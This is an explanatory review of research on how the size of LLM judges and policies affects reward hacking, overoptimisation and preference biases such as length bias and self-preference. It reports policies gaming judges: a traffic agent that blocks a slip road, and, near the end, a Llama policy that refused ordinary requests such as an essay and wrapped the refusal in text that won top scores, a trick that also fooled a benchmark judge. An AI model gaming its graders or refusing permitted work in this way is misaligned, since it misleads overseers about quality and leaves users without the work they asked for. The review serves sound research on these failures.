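# How model size relates to reward hacking and preference bias in LLM judges

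## Judges, reward hacking, preference bias and what "size" means

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades other models' answers by scoring them, comparing them or marking them as correct. Developers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could use. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. Judges now rank models on benchmarks and supply the reward from which other models learn. A multimodal judge, which receives images as well as text, can do either.

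Training requires many verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models on 192 prompts per step and had the judge read each pair of stories in both orders, which comes to roughly 177,000 verdicts over some 460 steps. A judge with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, written 4B) needs far less computation to deliver these than one with hundreds of billions, so it matters in practice whether the small judge is also easier to fool or more biased.

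### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This works well when the answers are close in quality, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Eight models make 28 pairs per question, and 80 make 3,160. Single-answer grading avoids this growth because the judge scores each answer on its own, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues warn that these scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when developers switch judge models.

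Reference-guided grading puts a correct solution into the prompt, and the judge checks the answer against it. This suits mathematics, where the judge may not know the right answer or may be misled by a wrong one. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

Different forms of judgment produce different errors. A pairwise verdict can depend on which answer comes first, while a single score can be too high for a whole class of answers. A check against a reference can pass an answer that is wrong or even empty. A judge's false positive rate is the share of such answers that it passes.

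A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning. A scalar reward model is a language model that developers have modified to output a single number instead of words and trained on pairs of answers ranked by people. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's number for an answer and σ maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises r for the answers people preferred and lowers it for the others. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a scalar model mostly returns the same number each time it is run, whereas a generative judge can write several different critiques of the same answer, and developers can add up the scores.

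### Proxy rewards and how training exploits them

A judge's mistakes affect later answers when its scores guide training, but not when it grades a finished set of answers on a benchmark. In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the quality that the developers want. To measure that quality, they need a gold standard kept out of the training loop, which can be human labels, verified answers or a stronger model.

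Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while quality by the gold standard stays the same or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the second choice is truly worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

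Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. No realistic judge, large or small, meets that standard. However, the definition only covers whether a bad pair of policies exists, not whether training will ever find it. Size could affect how soon a policy reaches the judge's errors and how much quality it loses there.

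Typically, the proxy and the true reward both rise at first, and then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) attributes this pattern to optimisation moving the policy away from its initial behaviour, where the proxy tracks the true reward, and towards behaviour where that correlation can break down.

A judge's high accuracy on a fixed test does not guarantee that it will provide a good training reward. Raychev and colleagues compared generative judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but policies trained with the other judges were better in seven of eight matched settings. Policy quality was measured by a 32B gold-standard judge, which agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. The two kinds of judge also went through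 different training, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Preference bias, and how it becomes a target

Preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour answers for reasons other than their quality. Three kinds recur in the literature. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Swapping the two answers exposes it, because a judge that picks whichever answer comes first both times has contradicted itself. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by adding rephrased copies of the items to numbered lists, which made the answers longer without adding information. Self-preference is a preference for the judge's own answers beyond what their quality explains.

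A fixed bias of this sort does limited harm on a benchmark. If a judge adds half a point for every 200 words, wordy models move up the ranking a little. The bias compounds when the same judge supplies the reward for training. The policy writes several answers to each question, the longer ones get a larger bonus, the update makes long answers more likely, and the next batch is longer still. This can happen without the policy having a model of the judge or any intention to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that when an AI judge replaces human annotators, the reward signal takes on the judge's blind spots and the policy can learn to exploit them.

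A policy can learn to exploit a judge's length bias or its preference for its own style, because the policy controls the length and style of its answers. It doesn't control whether its answer comes first or second in the prompt, so position bias mostly adds noise to the reward if the trainers shuffle the order.

### The judge's size and the policy's size

In reward hacking, the policy exploits the judge's errors, so "Are smaller models more prone to reward hacking?" is two questions. The first is whether a smaller judge rewards bad answers more when the policy stays the same. The second is whether a smaller policy exploits more or fewer of the judge's errors when the judge stays the same.

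Judge size and policy size could well have opposite effects on reward hacking. A small judge may have more errors to find, and a large policy may be better at finding them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that reward hacking becomes more likely as an agent's capabilities increase. If both hold, a claim about "small models" in general has no clear meaning. Raychev and colleagues varied the two sizes separately, with judges from 0.6B to 14B and policies from 0.6B to 8B. Studies of self-preference cannot separate the roles so easily, because the judge also wrote one of the answers, so using a larger model changes both the judge and an answer it grades.

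### What else changes with the parameter count

Other things tend to change along with a model's parameter count. Larger models are usually more capable in general, so what looks like an effect of size may be an effect of being able to answer the question correctly. They have often been trained on more text as well. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its 1B model on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words), the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. The largest model therefore has 27 times the parameters of the smallest and was trained on seven times as much data.

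Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can also differ between model sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3 models appear in many judge experiments because they come in many sizes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the five models from 0.6B to 14B were trained by distillation, which means they learned to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher, either the 32B or the 235B Qwen3 model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for the small models that accept images. The small models are therefore partly copies of the large ones, which could narrow the differences between sizes. It could also make self-preference harder to identify, since a student's answers may resemble its teacher's.

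A judge's accuracy can also depend on how much computation it uses for each judgment. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts per question from a 27B judge and added up the scores. Its accuracy on a standard test of reward models was comparable to that of a 671B judge asked once. A study that lets its large judge reason at length but limits its small judge to a one-word answer therefore varies both model size and computation per judgment. The parameter counts in Liu and colleagues' comparison also need careful interpretation, because the 671B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, and the two models come from different families.

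For these reasons, a size series, meaning several parameter counts of one family on the same test, is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. The sizes of many commercial models are not public, so researchers can compare only a "flagship" with a "mid-tier" model. Even when sizes are known, a small open model differs from GPT-4 in developer, data, architecture and post-training as well as size. Within a series, most of these other factors stay nearly constant. Experimenters can reduce the differences further by training every size on the same judging data, as Raychev and colleagues did, though they caution that their comparison still does not isolate parameter count from other differences between the models. A trend found in one family also needs to reappear in others before it counts as an effect of size.

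### When a judge's own answer really is better

Self-preference poses a separate measurement problem that bears directly on model size. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 60 times. That number alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge is biased. If independent graders who don't know which model wrote each answer also pick the judge's answers 60 times, there is no bias. If they pick them only 45 times, the judge has favored itself by 15 percentage points.

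*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the judge's rate of preferring itself minus its true win rate, then splits the result into undeserved wins and missed ones. In the second case, the graders preferred the rival's answer in 55 pairs and the judge's in 45. If the judge chose itself in 20 of the 55 and 40 of the 45, it had 20 undeserved wins and five missed ones, which gives the 15 points. The split matters because the two errors can cancel. A judge with 15 of each shows no net bias but is still wrong in 30 of 100 pairs.

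Better models write better answers, so raw win rates overstate how much strong judges favour themselves and understate it for weak ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers, shuffled and without names. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, compared with 30.2% for Qwen 3.5 122B and 18.8% for Qwen 3.8 27B. But the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first and the two Qwen models last. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave the same answer. On this measure all eight models favoured themselves, Opus by 0.97 places, the larger Qwen by 0.73 and the smaller by 0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself most, by 2.94 places.

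This measure also gives strong models less room to move their own answers up the ranking. The published figures imply that the other judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could move them up by at most one place, and it moved them up by nearly that much. The other judges are also language models, and the physicians' review was still incomplete when the study appeared.

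A second confound affects weak judges. A judge that could not answer a question may also be unable to grade it, and may then choose its own wrong answer nearly at random. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge picks that instead. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Weaker judges fail more questions, so they have more chances to guess this way. In comparisons across judge sizes, raw win rates therefore tend to overstate the bias of large judges, and counts of undeserved wins tend to overstate the bias of small ones.

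## Optimising against scalar reward models of different sizes

The cleanest measurements of how a grader's size affects reward hacking come from scalar reward models, because experimenters can train the same kind of model in many sizes on identical data, optimise a policy against each one and record when quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models that differed a thousandfold in size. They use "overoptimisation" for the point at which raising the proxy reward further makes the true result worse.

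### A large reward model in place of people

Finding that point with human quality judgments would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6B reward model instead. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and the team defined its scores as the true measure of quality. They used the policy to generate pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, then labelled the answer this gold model scored higher as the preferred one, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set aside 10,000 for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million (3M) to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also tried two models smaller than 3M, but dropped them because they did little better than chance.

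They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a question and they keep the one the proxy scores highest, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its answers score higher on the proxy.

One of the paper's examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a 12M proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Searching more answers had turned up one that the proxy overrated. Results for single questions are erratic, though, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions. From 30,000 answers to the same riddle, the proxy's pick was about a pothole and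 had a gold score of 0.55.

### Two laws for the rise and fall of the gold score

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard they had optimised. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For each answer the optimised policy might write, take the logarithm of how much more likely it is now than at the start, and average over the answers it does write. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, the laws use its square root:

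d = √KL(optimised policy ‖ starting policy)

For best-of-n selection, d can be calculated from n, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats (d ≈ 2.4), and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10 nats (d ≈ 3.2).

If R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, the best-of-n results fit

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and the reinforcement learning results fit

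R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both laws, α governs the early improvement and β governs how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Take an invented case of the first law with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The gold score climbs to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5 and is back at zero by d = 10. In general the peak lies at d = α/2β and has the height α²/4β, so doubling β to 0.2 halves both numbers, to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5. At d = 5, where the first reward model was at its best, the second has already lost the whole gain. (The numbers are for easy arithmetic only. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take roughly 200 billion answers per question.)

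Under the second law, the peak is even more sensitive to β. It occurs at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is βd. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 20 and raises its height from about 1.4 to about 5.

Gao and colleagues found the two laws by fitting different formulas to data, not by deriving them from a theory. They note that the second law is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

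d can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement and needed a larger d before the gold score fell. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of d.

### What a larger reward model changes

With the policy fixed at 1.2B parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-n, α and β both changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, so size affected only β. Under reinforcement learning, a smaller proxy therefore gave much the same initial gain in gold score per unit of distance, but the gold score peaked earlier and lower.

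Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different ways a proxy can fail. The first is random error in the proxy score. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then selecting for a high score selects equally for quality and error, and only half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of error can't make quality fall, because true quality still rises by half as much as the proxy score. They therefore attribute the decline mostly to a second failure, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. On this reading, the lower β of larger reward models means that they are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

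The proxies and the gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. Bigger proxies may have scored better partly because they resembled the gold model more closely, which would not make them better judges of what people want. The experiment also can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation, since the experiment doesn't measure mismatches between the labels and human intent.

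Larger reward models regain their advantage when developers train in rounds, collecting fresh comparisons on the latest policy's answers and updating the reward model each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that 160M reward models consistently led to higher gold scores than 70M ones in this setting. The difference was largest when the experimenters combined several reward models, for example by averaging an ensemble or taking its lowest score.

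Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that training in rounds should help most with small reward models. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the predicted gold score rises by βd log k, and β is highest for small models. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the rounds' distances sum to d. The 2022 experiments did not test either assumption over several rounds.

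### Size against data

A larger reward model takes more compute to run on every answer, so a developer might prefer to use a small one and collect more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that more data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. One pass over four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same data left it unchanged.

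The larger models did not pass the 2,000-comparison threshold much earlier than the small ones. Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicts some other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their set-up. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that error. If this holds, size helps by making the reward model more accurate, and enough extra data could give a small model the same protection.

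Although the 2022 paper gave no clean formula for the effect of data, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The formula comes from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes some fraction p of all answers relevant. The developer learns about quality only from the M comparisons. Two ceilings limit the gain. First, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point cannot gain more than σ√(2K), even with perfect information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no basis for preferring any answer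 outside that set. The policy can do no better than the best relevant answer in the set, and the best of m draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 log m). Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of these ceilings.

The first ceiling explains the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gold score grows in proportion to d, which is √K. The second implies steeply diminishing returns to data, because making √(log M) about 41% larger requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to a million. It also implies that the divergence budget, which determines when to stop optimising, should grow in step with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimising the proxy.

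Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a 70B gold reward model from the Llama family and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B built on Qwen3 base models. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score reached on 128 new prompts, choosing from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Because the gold model and the proxies came from different families, there is less reason here to suspect that larger proxies did well merely by resembling the gold model.

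With noiseless labels, the formula a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score at all three proxy sizes. A straight line in M explained only 57% for the 0.6B proxy. The exact shape is less certain, because a formula with log M instead of √(log M) explained 99.0% for that proxy, against 99.2% with the square root. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, both formulas explained about 95% or 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies, the only ones tested with noise.

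The law has no term for the size of the proxy, but size may still have an effect, for two reasons. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each proxy, so a larger proxy could gain more at every M while following a curve of the same form. The theory also assumes that all information about quality comes from the comparisons, whereas a real reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and a larger one may have learned enough to rank answers unlike any in the comparison data. The experiment supports the claim that returns to data diminish in a similar way at all three sizes, but it covers only a sevenfold range of sizes, compared with a thousandfold range in 2022.

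The law also may not carry over to actual training, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written and never trained a policy against the proxies. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write, and the proxy has the least information about those.

### Larger policies: less to gain, or better at cheating?

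Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of policy size by optimising a 6B policy against the same 12M reward model as the 1.2B policy. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Contrary to their expectations, it did not overoptimise more. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores, which shows how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was almost the same. A repeat with a 3B reward model gave similar results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes, only five times apart, are too few to establish a trend.

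*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained policies from 9B to 200B against a fixed 32B reward model. The average performance gain fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies gain less, and extends it to a wider range of sizes. It doesn't show how much the policies exploited the reward model, since a large policy can gain little simply because it was already good.

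Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reached the more worrying conclusion that more capable agents often earn more proxy reward but less true reward. They trained reinforcement learning agents in four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game. For each environment, they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies for it, and trained agents only on the proxies. They varied the agents' capability through network size, training time, action precision and observation noise. True reward fell as proxy reward rose with five of the nine proxies.

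In one traffic task, the true goal is a short average commute and the proxy is a high average speed. Suppose 20 cars would each travel at 50 km/h if they all merged onto a motorway. If one car stops on the slip road and blocks it, the other 19 might travel at 60 km/h, which raises the average speed to 57 km/h even though the stopped car never arrives. Small networks let the cars merge, but large ones learned to block the slip road. In four of the nine cases, Pan and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively past some level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply, which they call a phase transition. A trend measured on smaller agents would not predict this drop.

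The two 2022 papers measured different things, so their results can both be right. Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed rewards by hand, and each had a definite loophole that an agent needed a certain level of skill to use. A learned reward model's errors are spread across a huge number of possible answers, and even best-of-100 selection, which needs no skill, found one in the riddle about holes. Pan and colleagues' networks also differed in size by two to four orders of magnitude, and their agents learned their behaviour through the reward. Gao and colleagues instead started with two language models that could already follow instructions and measured how far each moved from that starting point.

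Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their laws might stop holding once models could. Language models have become far more capable since 2022, so their finding no effect of policy size is weak evidence about current models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, for example, the largest policy trained with a reasoning judge reached the highest peak but declined earliest.

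Training data confounds comparisons between policies of different sizes, as it does for judges. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that compute-optimal training increases parameters and text together. A larger policy may therefore exploit a reward more because it has learned from more text.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on pairs of answers instead of using a separate reward model. They make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy. The policy still contains an implicit reward. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, multiplied by a constant that controls how far the policy may move. Changing the model's size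 therefore changes both the policy and the reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarise Reddit posts. They used three direct alignment algorithms with seven settings of the constant, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, much as in the 2022 experiments. The 1B model overoptimised almost immediately under all three algorithms, and moved much further from its starting point than the larger models did under the same settings. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation, and its win rate showed little or no decline with one of the algorithms, IPO.

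To see what the models had learned to reward, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward they could predict from an answer's length alone. The share was much higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and higher at every size when the model had to stay close to its starting point. Models that moved further generally relied on length less, so the 1B model's greater movement can't explain its greater reliance on length. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with little capacity relies on simple features, and length is one of the simplest in human preference data.

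This is a plausible way for small size to cause length bias, but length was only part of the problem. The 2.8B model still overoptimised when the experimenters added a length correction to its training, and the correction may have made the overoptimisation worse. It is also unclear whether the extra capacity helps the network as a policy or as an implicit reward model, because the 6.9B network was better in both roles.

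## Training with generative judges of different sizes

A generative judge, unlike a scalar reward model, can reason before it gives its verdict, so a small judge that reasons might be as hard to exploit as a much larger one that doesn't. Two studies from 2026 trained policies against judges of several sizes, with and without reasoning. Both found that, among judges that didn't reason, larger ones led to policies with better peak performance, but the studies reached opposite conclusions about reasoning.

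### Gold Elo

Raychev and colleagues started from pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to output only a verdict, and used it as the gold judge. They then used the gold judge's labels on about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories to train smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B.

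Judges of each size came in two versions. The verdict-only judge learned to output "A" or "B" by imitating the gold judge's labels. The reasoning judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it whenever its verdict matched the gold label, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The policies were trained with an online form of DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the trainer dropped the pair. Because the stories came from the current policy, they could become less like the human-written stories the judge was trained on as training went on.

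To track quality, Raychev and colleagues saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts every ten steps. The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and the wins and losses gave each snapshot a rating of the kind used in chess, called Gold Elo. If two snapshots have ratings R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the gold judge prefers a story from the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

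A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences within one pool of comparisons are meaningful.

The training judge can rate snapshots in the same way, and reward hacking appears when its rating rises while the gold judge's falls. When a 4B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460. The policy's Gold Elo fell from 803 to 501 over the same steps, so the gold judge should prefer the stories from step 320 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time.

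### Judge size with the policy fixed at 4B

Larger verdict-only judges produced better policies. In a pool that compared all the main runs, the 4B policy peaked at a Gold Elo of 1,488 with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge, so increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. Larger reasoning judges also tended to produce better policies, but less consistently. The policy peaked slightly higher with the 8B reasoning judge (1,507) than with the 14B one (1,451).

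It is less clear how judge size affects when the decline starts. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy peaked around step 320 under the 4B judge, step 460 under the 8B judge and step 440 under the 14B judge, which suggests that a larger judge delays the decline. With verdict-only judges of 4B to 14B, the peaks all came between steps 420 and 460. The main comparison stopped at about step 460, so it would not show any later decline.

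Despite their paper's title, Raychev and colleagues call their formulas descriptive fits and do not claim to have found a law. They fitted

Y = b₀ + b₁ log P + b₂ log J + M(b₃ + b₄ log P + b₅ log J),

where Y is the average Gold Elo of a run's five best snapshots, P is the policy's size and J the judge's size. M is 1 for a reasoning judge and 0 for a verdict-only judge, so the last bracket lets the two kinds of judge have different slopes. For verdict-only judges, each doubling of the judge went with 136 more points and each doubling of the policy with 176. For reasoning judges the figures were 116 and 119. A gain of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons with the policy from the smaller judge.

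The formula accounts for 95% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula has six coefficients fitted to only 16 configurations. Each configuration had a single training run, and the same gold judge both picked the best snapshots and rated them. The direction of the judge-size effect is better supported than its exact slope.

### Policy size with the judge fixed at 4B

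Under the verdict-only 4B judge, larger policies reached a higher Gold Elo, from 0.6B up to 8B. Under the 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy again reached the highest peak but began to decline at about step 130. The 4B policy declined from about step 320, and the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run.

One possible explanation is that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Raychev and colleagues mention this but caution that the curves don't identify a mechanism or show that extra policy capacity is itself harmful. A larger policy may also change more at each step. Plotting quality against distance from the starting policy, as Gao and colleagues did for scalar reward models, could help separate these explanations. However, the surviving distance records are partly smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues don't rely on them.

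Whether a larger policy or a larger judge worked better depended on the kind of judge. With verdict-only judges, an 8B policy trained with a 4B judge averaged 1,645 points over its five best snapshots, while a 4B policy trained with an 8B judge averaged 1,513. With reasoning judges, the 8B policy averaged 1,402 and the 4B policy 1,488. The advantage of verdict-only judges over reasoning judges also increased with policy size. With a 4B judge, verdict-only training led in peak Gold Elo by 113 points for the 1.7B policy, 135 for the 4B policy and 302 for the 8B policy. For the 0.6B policy, reasoning judges led by 35 points, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

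Training length also affects these comparisons. Over the eight matched pairs of runs, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with verdict-only judges lost 60. A developer who stops at the peak would therefore see a smaller gap between the two kinds of judge than one who trains for the full 460 steps. Stopping the judge's own training early could also help. Policies trained with a 4B reasoning judge were better when the judge had been trained for 250 steps than for 300, although the 300-step version was more accurate on the fixed test (82.3% against 79.2%).

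### When reasoning judges seem to win

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general instructions instead of stories. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and it scored each answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, with verdict-only versions from 1.7B to 14B and reasoning versions from 1.7B to 8B.

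The verdict-only judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges were first distilled from the gold judge, learning to reproduce its written reasoning and scores, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Three Llama and Qwen policies with 4B to 8B parameters were trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained with a verdict-only judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges generally delayed this fall and raised the peak gold score, much as larger scalar reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but no judge size prevented the hacking. With the 14B judge, Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, and then giving the judge marking criteria written by the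 gold judge, but neither stopped the hacking.

The effect of reasoning depended on the judge's size. With the 1.7B reasoning judge, gold scores still rose and then fell, but they peaked higher and fell less than with the verdict-only judge of the same size. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The 4B reasoning judge was no better than the largest verdict-only judge, a 14B model, on a fixed test. Their agreement with the gold judge was 85.9 and 87.8, respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. However, the policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge got far higher gold scores than the one trained with the 14B verdict-only judge.

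But the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned its high scores by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding the refusal with text that made refusing look correct. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 100 outputs they inspected. In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success. The policy wrote no essay, and the gold judge gave the response a 9. The judge's instructions already included a warning to mark down answers crafted to earn a high score, and stronger warnings didn't help.

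The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. The policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 86.2% there with a similar trick.

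*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* therefore provides no evidence that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, says the hacking moved to the gold judge. Some of the slow early rise in gold scores may be real improvement, but the gold scores alone can't show whether it is.

### Why the two studies rank reasoning differently

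The two studies differ in task, training algorithm and length, but a follow-up experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that how the reasoning judges learned affected the results. They trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing them the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained with these judges failed in the same way as policies trained with verdict-only judges, receiving high scores from the training judge but low scores from the gold judge.

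Accuracy does not explain the difference. The 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 86.0 on agreement with the gold judge, almost the same as the 4B judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Yet gold scores were high after training with the 4B judge and low after training with the 8B judge.

Like the reasoning judges that failed here, those of Raychev and colleagues were trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and their gold judge gave no reasoning for them to copy. The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, since in both, judges that taught themselves to reason could be exploited.

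The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's mistakes along with its reasoning. If so, a policy that learns to exploit a reasoning judge's mistakes will also score well with the gold judge. This would explain why gold scores rose for policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges but eventually fell with the 1.7B one, which may have copied the gold judge too poorly to share its mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it concerns only agreement between the judges, not the quality of the answers.

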